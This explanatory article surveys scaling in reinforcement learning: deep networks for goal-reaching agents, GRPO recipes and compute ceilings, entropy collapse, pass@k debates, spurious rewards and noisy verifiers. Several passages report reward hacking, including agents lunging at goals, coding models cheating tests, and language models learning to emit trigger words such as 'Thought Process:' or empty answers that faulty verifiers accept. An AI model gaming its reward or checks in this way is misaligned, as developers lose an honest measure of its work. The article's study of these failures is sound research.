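The largest relative gain from depth, about a thousandfold, came on Humanoid Big Maze, but only because the shallow agent almost never reached the goal. The deep agent still spent 94% of its time elsewhere. The Humanoid result is more impressive because the simulated person walked upright to the target with 16 layers, whereas with 4 it fell over or threw itself at the target. Gains often came in jumps like this one, so a test at 8 layers could have suggested that depth was useless on a task where 16 would have worked.

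Adding layers also used parameters more efficiently than widening them. On Humanoid, a network with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed one with 4 layers of 2,048, despite having far fewer parameters. On one humanoid maze, scores kept rising up to 1,024 layers, although the 1,024-layer run took 134 hours, compared with about 3 for the 4-layer version. The critic had 1,024 layers in that run, but the policy network stayed at 512 because its loss exploded early in training when it was deeper.

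Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, gathered by a third network, to test whether deep networks learned more from the same data or just collected better data. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the third network was deep. Both learners did badly when the third network was shallow and explored poorly, so extra depth helped little without good data.

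That may help explain some of the failures. When agents learned from a fixed dataset and could not explore, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three environments and slightly improved it in the third. Adding layers also failed to help with other objectives. Soft actor-critic and TD3, two standard algorithms that learn partly from their own estimates of future reward, gained nothing beyond 4 layers and sometimes got worse. A newer method of that type, in *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026), likewise gained almost nothing from the last layers added. Depth did not generally improve imitation of recorded behaviour either, though it helped one goal-directed version on some tasks.

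Follow-up studies suggest that some of the 64 layers were making up for other weaknesses in the setup. In *ANCRe* (2026), a 16-layer network with rearranged shortcuts matched or beat a standard 64-layer residual network on the same kind of task. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) changed the objective so that the critic predicts when the agent will reach its goal. Its 32-layer agents clearly outperformed contrastive agents of up to 64 layers in 7 of 12 environments. In a maze enlarged to four times its usual dimensions, they succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 30% for the contrastive method.

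An early version of that objective rewarded the agent only for reaching the goal. On Humanoid, adding layers raised the share of attempts that touched the goal from below 40% to 100%, but the figure lunged at the goal and fell over, so it spent almost no time there. Extra depth had made the agent better at reward hacking. Once the objective required the agent to stay at the goal for 32 consecutive steps, time spent there also rose with depth, to nearly 600 steps out of 1,000.

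*Three Steps at a Time* (2026) kept the contrastive method but trained it on sequences of three actions. With this change, a 2-layer network did about as well on Ant Hardest Maze as a 16-layer network trained the usual way. On Humanoid, the advantage persisted as the networks got deeper, so developers can combine longer action sequences and deeper networks.

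## Reinforcement learning recipes and the ceilings they set

Language models also go through reinforcement learning, usually after learning to predict text, and developers have quickly increased the compute they use for it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for its reasoning model o3 as for the earlier o1. Much of this training uses maths and programming problems, because a program can check the answers. Coding models sometimes cheat the tests, but in maths the reward is usually close to what developers want. The training setup is therefore the first thing to check when these runs level off early.

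### Learning from a group of answers

Most current recipes build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often 16. It samples its words at random, so the answers differ.
2. A verifier, such as a program that compares the final answer with the known solution, gives each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0.
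3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The update makes every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage and less likely in answers with a negative one. A limit called clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% at a time.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, it gets about +3.9, so rare successes have a larger effect. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so any mistaken steps in a correct answer also get a positive one.

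If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16. This chance is 1.6% when the model succeeds 0.1% of the time, about 81% when it succeeds 10% of the time, and 15% when it succeeds 99% of the time. A run can therefore stall because its problems are too hard or because the model has mastered them.

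Bigger groups are more likely to contain both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, a group of 512 answers has a 40% chance of being mixed, but it takes 32 times as much compute as a group of 16. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on when bigger groups are worth the extra compute. The best group size grew with the compute budget and then levelled off. With small groups, the model learned quickly but reached a plateau early, while groups of up to 2,048 answers did no better than groups of 512. Bigger groups mainly made the model more consistent at the easier problems it could already solve, and helped it find rare correct answers to hard ones.

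### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri's team spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning maths. They tracked the pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and fitted this curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Once C is much larger than Cmid, the gap between R and A shrinks as a power of compute, as the gap between loss and its floor does in the basic scaling law.

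To see why the ceiling matters so much, suppose two recipes both have R0 = 0.30, B = 1 and Cmid = 2,000 hours, but different ceilings.

| | Pass rate at 16,000 hours | Pass rate at 160,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 0.52 | 49.6% | 51.7% |
| Ceiling of 0.61 | 57.6% | 60.6% |

At 16,000 hours, using ten times more compute adds about 2 points to the first recipe's score, while switching to the second recipe adds 8. The second recipe passes 52% after about 4,900 hours, and the first never reaches that level.

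Khatri and colleagues combined the best-performing settings into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested whether the curve could predict a long run. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of training and continued to 100,000, and the results stayed close to the prediction. This was a fairly easy test, because the forecast covered a single doubling of training on a nearly flat part of the curve. By the fitted constants, the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 hours and would make 98% by 100,000. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a much larger increase in compute.

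The estimated ceiling still depended on the type of curve. A power law fitted to the same 50,000 hours put the ceiling at 100%, but the run was levelling off near 65%.

Work from 2026 suggests using these forecasts with care. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derived conditions under which an S-shaped curve, or a straight line against the logarithm of compute, approximates this kind of training. How reliably they could predict later results from earlier ones depended on the training problems and the subject tested. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses only the straight line, because fitting the full curve requires runs long enough to show the plateau, and developers most want to know the ceiling before they pay for such a run.

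### What moved the ceiling and what moved only the speed

The most striking change was to numerical precision. In these experiments, some GPUs generated answers while others updated the model, so the answers often came from a slightly older version. To correct for this, the update weights each token by its probability as computed on the training GPUs, divided by its probability as computed on the GPUs that generated it.

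But the two sets of GPUs run different software with different rounding errors, so they give slightly different probabilities even when their parameters are identical. The correction treats this difference as a real change in the model. The mismatch is worst in the last layer, which gives every possible token a score. The model converts these scores to probabilities with an exponential, so an error of 0.1 in the score of an unlikely token changes its probability by about 10%. Calculating that layer with 32-bit numbers on both sets of GPUs reduces the mismatch, and in the basic recipe this raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. More training time could not have made up the difference, presumably because the rounding errors persist throughout the run.

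The choice of loss also changed the ceiling. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, ignores a token once its probability has moved past the clipping limit in the direction of the update. CISPO, another loss, keeps such tokens but caps their weight, and it reached a much higher ceiling. DAPO's ceiling also depended on the exact clipping limit, a setting that people might expect to affect only the speed of training.

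The size of these effects depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues took the finished ScaleRL recipe, returned one setting at a time to its old value, and trained each version for 16,000 hours. Almost all the ceilings were within 0.02 of each other, about as much as the ceiling varied between identical runs. Removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though the fix still helped a larger one. Going back to DAPO mostly reduced speed, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. The nine-point gain from higher precision is therefore what the fix added to a weaker recipe, whose loss was more sensitive to errors in the ratio.

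How the loss averages over answers and rescales advantages mainly affected speed. Dropping problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling in one comparison, but Khatri's team count it among the choices that mostly affect speed.

Three larger changes raised the ceiling even with the full recipe in place. The last column below is calculated from the fitted constants.

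| Run | GPU-hours to half the possible gain | Ceiling | Share of the gain made by 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 0.610 | 97% |
| Batch size 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 0.645 | 66% |
| Up to about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 0.645 | 66% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 0.710 | 90% |

Bigger batches and longer answers both slowed early training, so a short trial would have favoured smaller batches and shorter answers, even though their ceiling was lower. Runs with small batches also stopped improving on separate benchmarks while their pass rate on held-out problems kept rising.

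Some recipes broke down before reaching any ceiling. The DeepSeek-style GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 hours, as more of its answers were cut off at the length limit. At a batch size of 768, runs usually deteriorated once 10 to 15% of answers were cut off, and did not recover without intervention. ScaleRL kept that share below 5% for most of training.

### Entropy collapse

Another explanation for the ceiling is that the model runs out of variety. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and is zero when the model is certain of each one. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply early in training unless they intervened to prevent it. Across eleven models, it dropped by 73% in the first twelfth of training, by which time the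 models had made 76% of their eventual performance gain.

They fitted another formula, linking performance R to entropy H: R = −a·e^H + b. Here e^H is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Under this formula, performance rises as that number shrinks, and reaches its maximum, b − a, when only one option is left and H is zero.

Entropy falls because the tokens with the highest advantages tend to be ones to which the model already gives high probability, so each update makes likely tokens even more likely. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise traces most of the entropy collapse to tokens with positive advantages. As entropy falls, the 16 answers in a group become more alike. More groups are then all correct or all wrong, which leaves the model less to learn from.

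Cui's team proposed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrain updates on the tokens that reduce entropy most. In notes published with their code, they report average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

But entropy is a poor guide to how well a run will do. Khatri and colleagues compared runs with two batch sizes. Entropy fell almost identically in both, but the larger batch did much better on benchmarks throughout. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove a 7-billion-parameter model's entropy close to zero early on, and the model still finished with 71% on a maths benchmark. Another model of that size, trained with Clip-Cov, which is meant to preserve entropy, dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, so almost every answer in every group failed and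 the updates carried little information to help it recover.

Adding randomness can also hurt training. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that rewarding entropy while penalising drift from the original model helped on easy problems but made training unstable on hard ones. Low entropy may well limit some runs, but the formula describes a correlation, and the ceiling it predicts applies only if nothing else about the training changes.

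### Does the training add abilities?

A higher pass rate could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves ones it could already solve. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For example, a model might solve one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time before training, then 90% and 0% of the time afterwards. Its pass@1 across the two problems would rise from 15.5% to 45%, but its pass@256 would fall from about 96% to 50%.

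In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat the original models in maths, programming and visual reasoning when each had one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On a set of competition problems, the original model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model could.

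Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue's team read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems and found that the original model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The trained model's lower entropy, which makes its answers less varied, explains only part of the gap, since some of it remained when the team made the answers as varied as the original's. The team concluded that current methods do not teach fundamentally new reasoning. Training on answers from a stronger model, by contrast, consistently raised pass@k.

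The main challenge came from *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA. According to Khatri's team, the project trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks, and claimed to find solution strategies beyond the original model's reach. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains how a similar run kept going. The training penalised drift from a reference copy of the model, and engineers replaced that copy with a recent version whenever progress stalled or scores dropped. Scores rose by 14.7% in maths and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but these are single-attempt gains and cannot settle the dispute. The method did not remove the ceiling either, as NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps its gains shrank, and performance stagnated or even got worse.

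It is hard to tell whether a large language model has learned something new, because nobody knows everything in its training text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. The model learned rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "dff" with "b". It then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to apply the rules one at a time on harder problems. It received a reward only for reaching the right letter in the right format.

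Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of the 80 test problems in 1,024 attempts, and none at the two hardest levels. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several rules into one valid step, which was not in its earlier training.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model on its own correct answers. The copy improved faster at first but then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts broke the rules. A correct answer can contain an invalid step, which simple imitation also copies. Comparing answers within a group discourages steps that are more common in failed answers. The team got a similar result when they trained an existing 4-billion-parameter language model to simplify logic circuits. Both tasks rewarded shortcuts by design, so they show that such training can produce new procedures, but not how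 often it does.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both outcomes with the same method. After training on maths, the most common result was higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024, especially on maths problems. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model.

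Their theory also shows that higher pass@1024 does not prove that a strategy is new. The model may already have used the strategy once in 100,000 attempts, and training may have made it common. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so whether an ability was "already there" depends on how many attempts we allow. For a user who makes at most a hundred attempts, going from one success in 100,000 to one in ten is in practice a new ability. Yue's general conclusion is therefore too strong, but the loss of coverage the team measured is real and common.

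### Is reinforcement learning an inefficient use of compute?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning scales poorly enough to slow AI progress. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on AIME, a maths competition. Letting the model reason with 100 times more compute raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At the slower rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training compute. In a later chart for o3, scores rose at roughly the same rate, from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more training compute.

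One reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning provides little information per answer. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

Ord thinks the early gains were still worth the compute because developers had used so little of it on this stage. Khatri and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the compute for its earlier training. At that share, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds about a third to the total compute. Once the two stages use equal amounts, as a chart from xAI suggested they did for Grok 4, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that matching the jump between two generations of GPT through reinforcement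 learning alone would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 that would add little to the total.

The million-fold figure is the weakest part of the argument. It combines rough conversions between three kinds of compute. The slopes come mostly from one company's models on one competition, and were read from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* points out that the slope also depends on where a model is on its curve. It is steepest in the middle and shallow near either end, so one benchmark cannot give a general conversion rate between kinds of compute.

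Khatri's results partly support Ord. With a fixed model, recipe and set of problems, the curve flattens, and returns eventually fall below even the slow, steady rate he assumed. But developers can change all three, which weakens his extrapolation. Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so putting more compute into the original model can make later reinforcement learning more effective. Longer answers also raised the ceiling. Even with these gains, the longer reasoning that Ord credits with most of the benefit of reinforcement learning makes every later use of the model more expensive.

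## Wrong objectives that still produced gains

Training a model on the wrong objective can still improve it. Language models have gained most of their abilities by predicting text, though few people want text prediction for its own sake. Some have also scored higher on maths tests after training that rewarded their answers at random.

### Why predicting text teaches useful abilities

Suppose a training text reads "the train left at 14:05 and arrived 95 minutes later, at". A model that can predict only that a time comes next might spread its probability evenly over 100 times of day, for a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. A model that can add minutes might give 15:40 a probability of 90%, for a loss of about 0.1. Learning arithmetic therefore lowers the loss, even though the objective doesn't mention arithmetic. So does learning the capital of Peru, or how to work out who "she" is in a story.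 Predicting text draws on so many skills that a better predictor is usually more capable in general.

The objective departs from truth because it rewards predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. If 70% of the texts that mention a superstition repeat it as true, the best predictor gives the superstition a probability of 70%, and a user who takes the most likely continuation gets a falsehood. Likely text is not always helpful either. Questions on the web often come in lists, so a good prediction of what follows a question may be another question.

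### Larger models that did worse

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and politics, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. The largest models, from families such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, were generally the least truthful. We should expect this if models pick up false answers from their training text, since a larger model learns more of that text, including its myths. Lin and colleagues thought that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) with an objective other than imitating text was more promising than scaling alone.

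The Inverse Scaling Prize then offered up to $250,000 in total for more tasks of this kind. Each entry included a text-completion dataset, an argument for its importance, and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on it (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023).

Many of the declines reversed at larger scale. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) retested eleven prize tasks on larger models, and on six of them performance fell with size and then recovered. With a single worked demonstration in the prompt, every task became either U-shaped or flat, and having the models write out intermediate steps turned many of the U-shapes into steady improvement. One plausible reason is that these tasks contain a misleading approach that medium-sized models are capable enough to follow but only larger models are capable enough to avoid.

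These results are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the models tested had only learned to predict text, whereas current assistants receive a lot of further training. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report found that the version trained only to predict text was just slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and that the large improvement came after training on human feedback, which fits Lin's advice. The 2021 ranking is therefore weak evidence about today's models. A high score on the same questions is also weak evidence, because they have been public for five years and are probably in the training data.

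### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

The loss on web text can also be a poor guide to how good a model will be after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies improved with more pretraining, up to the last one at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token copy, and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks. The 3-trillion-token copy was roughly level with one that had seen only 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining had not made the model better for this use.

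These copies came from a single run with a decaying learning rate, so they differed in more than the amount of training. To avoid this, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Eventually this extra damage outweighed the gains from more text, so models trained for longer made worse predictions once noise was added.

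Their theory shows how this can happen in a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, from largest to smallest. Learning a feature of size σ lowers the loss by σ², but noise in the weights then disturbs that feature, which adds 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the network's width and γ is the size of the noise. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of size 2 lowers the loss by 4, and the noise adds back 1. Learning a feature of size 0.3 lowers the loss by only 0.09, and the noise adds 0.15, so the loss rises by 0.06 overall.

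Fine-tuning changes the weights less randomly than noise does, but the pattern was similar. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning protects old knowledge but can stop the model from learning the new task well. Even with the rate tuned for each task, heavily pretrained models with 30 million parameters ended up worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on four of six tasks, and worse at the new task itself on two.

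The team did not find the effect in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens, which is the main reason for caution. That model saw only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model, so the effect may depend on this ratio, on model size, or on both. The evidence is strong enough to concern someone who plans to train a small model for a very long time, but it doesn't show that the largest models are near this point.

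### Rewarding answers at random

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's maths model, with the group-based method GRPO and varied only the reward rule. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
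| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (each answer had a 50% probability of a reward) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers worked nearly as well as rewarding right ones. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to correct, and that a model has to reason fairly well and present its answer properly to reach any particular answer, even a wrong one. Some of the "wrong" labels may also have been right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, describes a project that built labels from a model's own mistakes and found that 16.4% of those labels were correct.

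The results did not carry over well to other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse when the reward had little to do with correctness.

### How a random reward can change a model

Random rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down. Shao and colleagues trace the imbalance between upward and downward pushes to GRPO's clipping. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than 20% in one round, clipping blocks further pushes in that direction but still allows pushes in the opposite direction.

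Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example of how clipping makes likely tokens likelier, whatever the rewards are. A token with a probability of 50% has limits at 40% and 60%, so random updates mostly leave it where it was. A token at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach. Only the lower limit can affect it, so its probability tends to rise. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing the model's entropy. When Shao's team removed clipping, the reliable gain disappeared, and accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run.

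Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B partly by strengthening a useful habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, although the model could not run it and had to guess the output. It got 61% of these answers right, compared with 28% of the answers without code. Random rewards raised the share with code to about 96%. At the original accuracies, this switch would add only 10 of the 21 points gained, so other changes must have helped too. But starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 22 points, because writing code did not help that model.

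### Had the model seen the test?

Wu's team proposed a different explanation, that MATH-500 problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. They gave each model the first 60% of every problem and asked it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

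They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Correct rewards, which gave partial credit for close answers, steadily raised Qwen's performance beyond the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only errors quickly ruined the model. Shao's own results are similar. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose problems date from after the models' training data, correct rewards were clearly ahead, and the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

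Leakage and clipping could work together. If a model has memorised an answer, the answer's tokens already have high probability, and clipping raises it further. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise hypothesises that such training shifts the model towards retrieving memorised answers.

Part of the gain may also come from a poor starting measurement. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on questions in the official chat format, and that much of the maths model's apparent improvement only brought it back to its score without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, it should at least beat a well-prompted version of the original model.

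Leaked answers do not explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised an OLMo-2 model from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems, even though the training questions consisted of random tokens. The gain depended on keeping an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction also specified how to write the final answer, so some of the gain may come from formatting. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, and the model almost never used code on either.

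Uninformative rewards can probably improve results by bringing out something a model already does, such as writing code, following a format or recalling an answer. Leakage probably inflated the MATH-500 results a great deal. Either way, the gains have a limit, because more training cannot keep bringing out the same habit once nearly every answer shows it. When Shao's team varied the probability of a random reward from 0.1% to 70%, all the runs eventually reached similar accuracy and stayed there.

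### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Real verifiers are rarely completely random, but they do make mistakes. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculated how many mistakes training can tolerate. They use the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers it accepts. The group-based update compares each answer's reward with the average, so the result depends on the difference, J = TPR − FPR.

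Suppose half of a model's answers to a problem are right.

- **J above zero.** The verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so J = 0.7. The mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.50. Right answers get an average advantage of (0.90 − 0.55)/0.50 = +0.7, and wrong ones get −0.7. Training makes right answers more common.
- **J below zero.** The verifier accepts 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so J = −0.1. The mean and standard deviation are the same, but right answers now get −0.1 and wrong ones +0.1. Training makes wrong answers more common, and extra compute makes the model worse.

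If p is the share of wrong answers, the simplest version of the theory gives its rate of change as

dp/dt = −η·(J/σ)·p²·(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction.

Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems, randomly flipping unit-test verdicts. Each row is the average of five runs.

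| TPR | FPR | J | Problems solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Training switches from helping to hurting where the theory predicts. A verifier that accepts every right answer is still useful even if it also accepts 70% of wrong ones, but training with a slightly misleading verifier destroyed nearly all of the model's ability.

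In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, so J alone does not determine the result. The formula can explain this. Early on, most answers are wrong, so accepting 70% of them makes the rewards vary more, and dividing by the larger standard deviation weakens the push towards right answers. With the groups of eight used in this experiment, the initial push is about a fifth weaker. Rad's team instead connect the result to the theory's late-training rates, but those rates are better for the verifier with no false negatives, which did worse.

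The theory also predicts that noise changes only the speed of learning as long as J is positive, and that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. The doubling is about right when half of the model's answers are wrong. But if only 1% are wrong, and the verifier accepts 25% of wrong answers and rejects 25% of correct ones (also a J of 0.5), the same formula predicts that learning will be about nine times slower than with a perfect verifier. The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to tell whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

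Noise can also lower the final result. Many recipes penalise drift from the original model. In the theory, this penalty stops learning before accuracy is perfect, and the smaller J is, the lower the accuracy at which learning stops. Gupta and Joshi describe runs with such a penalty, a fixed amount of training and no clipping, in which random errors lowered the final result by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

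Other experiments mostly support the rule about direction. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the peak reward on unit tests only from 0.892 to 0.869, though each figure comes from a single run. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of maths questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. When the rewards for half of the questions were flipped, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower progress.

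The rule does not predict Shao's results. Random rewards have a J of zero, and rewarding only particular wrong answers makes J negative, yet both raised Qwen's score by more than 20 points. J describes only how the reward affects right and wrong answers to the training problems, not side effects such as more code or better formatting, which can help on other problems. Rad's model gained only 0.6 points at J = 0, perhaps because it had no such habits for training to strengthen.

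### Errors a model can learn to cause

The theory treats errors as random, meaning that the verifier is equally likely to misjudge any wrong answer, so a model cannot learn to cause them. If errors instead depend on something in the answer, such as a keyword, the model can learn to cause them, and a low error rate at the start then offers little protection.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers, 10% of ordinary wrong answers, and every wrong answer that contains a certain word. If the word appears in 1% of wrong answers, the false-positive rate is 10.9% and J is 0.79, which looks excellent. But wrong answers with the word are always rewarded, while right answers are rewarded only 90% of the time, so training makes wrong answers with the word more common. Once every wrong answer contains the word, the same verifier has a false-positive rate of 100% and a J of −0.1.

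Egashira and colleagues, as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, tested verifier errors of this kind on arithmetic tasks. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. When it accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger text and how much more reward that text brought. A trigger that worked only half the time did not spread, because correct answers still earned more reward.

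The same thing happens with verifiers that nobody has sabotaged. In one training run in the survey, the verifier was a language model that tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning. The words "Thought Process:" came to make up 94% of the trained model's outputs. In another experiment with an AI judge, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the judge accepted.

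Some errors follow a pattern that the model cannot exploit. For instance, a program that checks answers may reject correct ones because they use unusual notation. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. These errors usually do limited damage. In one case, fixing them raised accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

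## More capable agents trained on a misspecified reward

A more capable agent may be better at finding flaws in its reward. It may also be better at the intended task, and so have less to gain from cheating. In experiments with simulated cars, epidemics and patients, a flawed reward often did more harm as agents became more capable. In later experiments with language models, larger models cheated less than smaller ones, or about as much.

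### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards across four environments and scored the agents with a separate formula for the true objective. In the traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the epidemic simulator, it tightens or loosens social distancing in a population based on Austin, Texas. The other two environments are Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river, and a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes who needs insulin.

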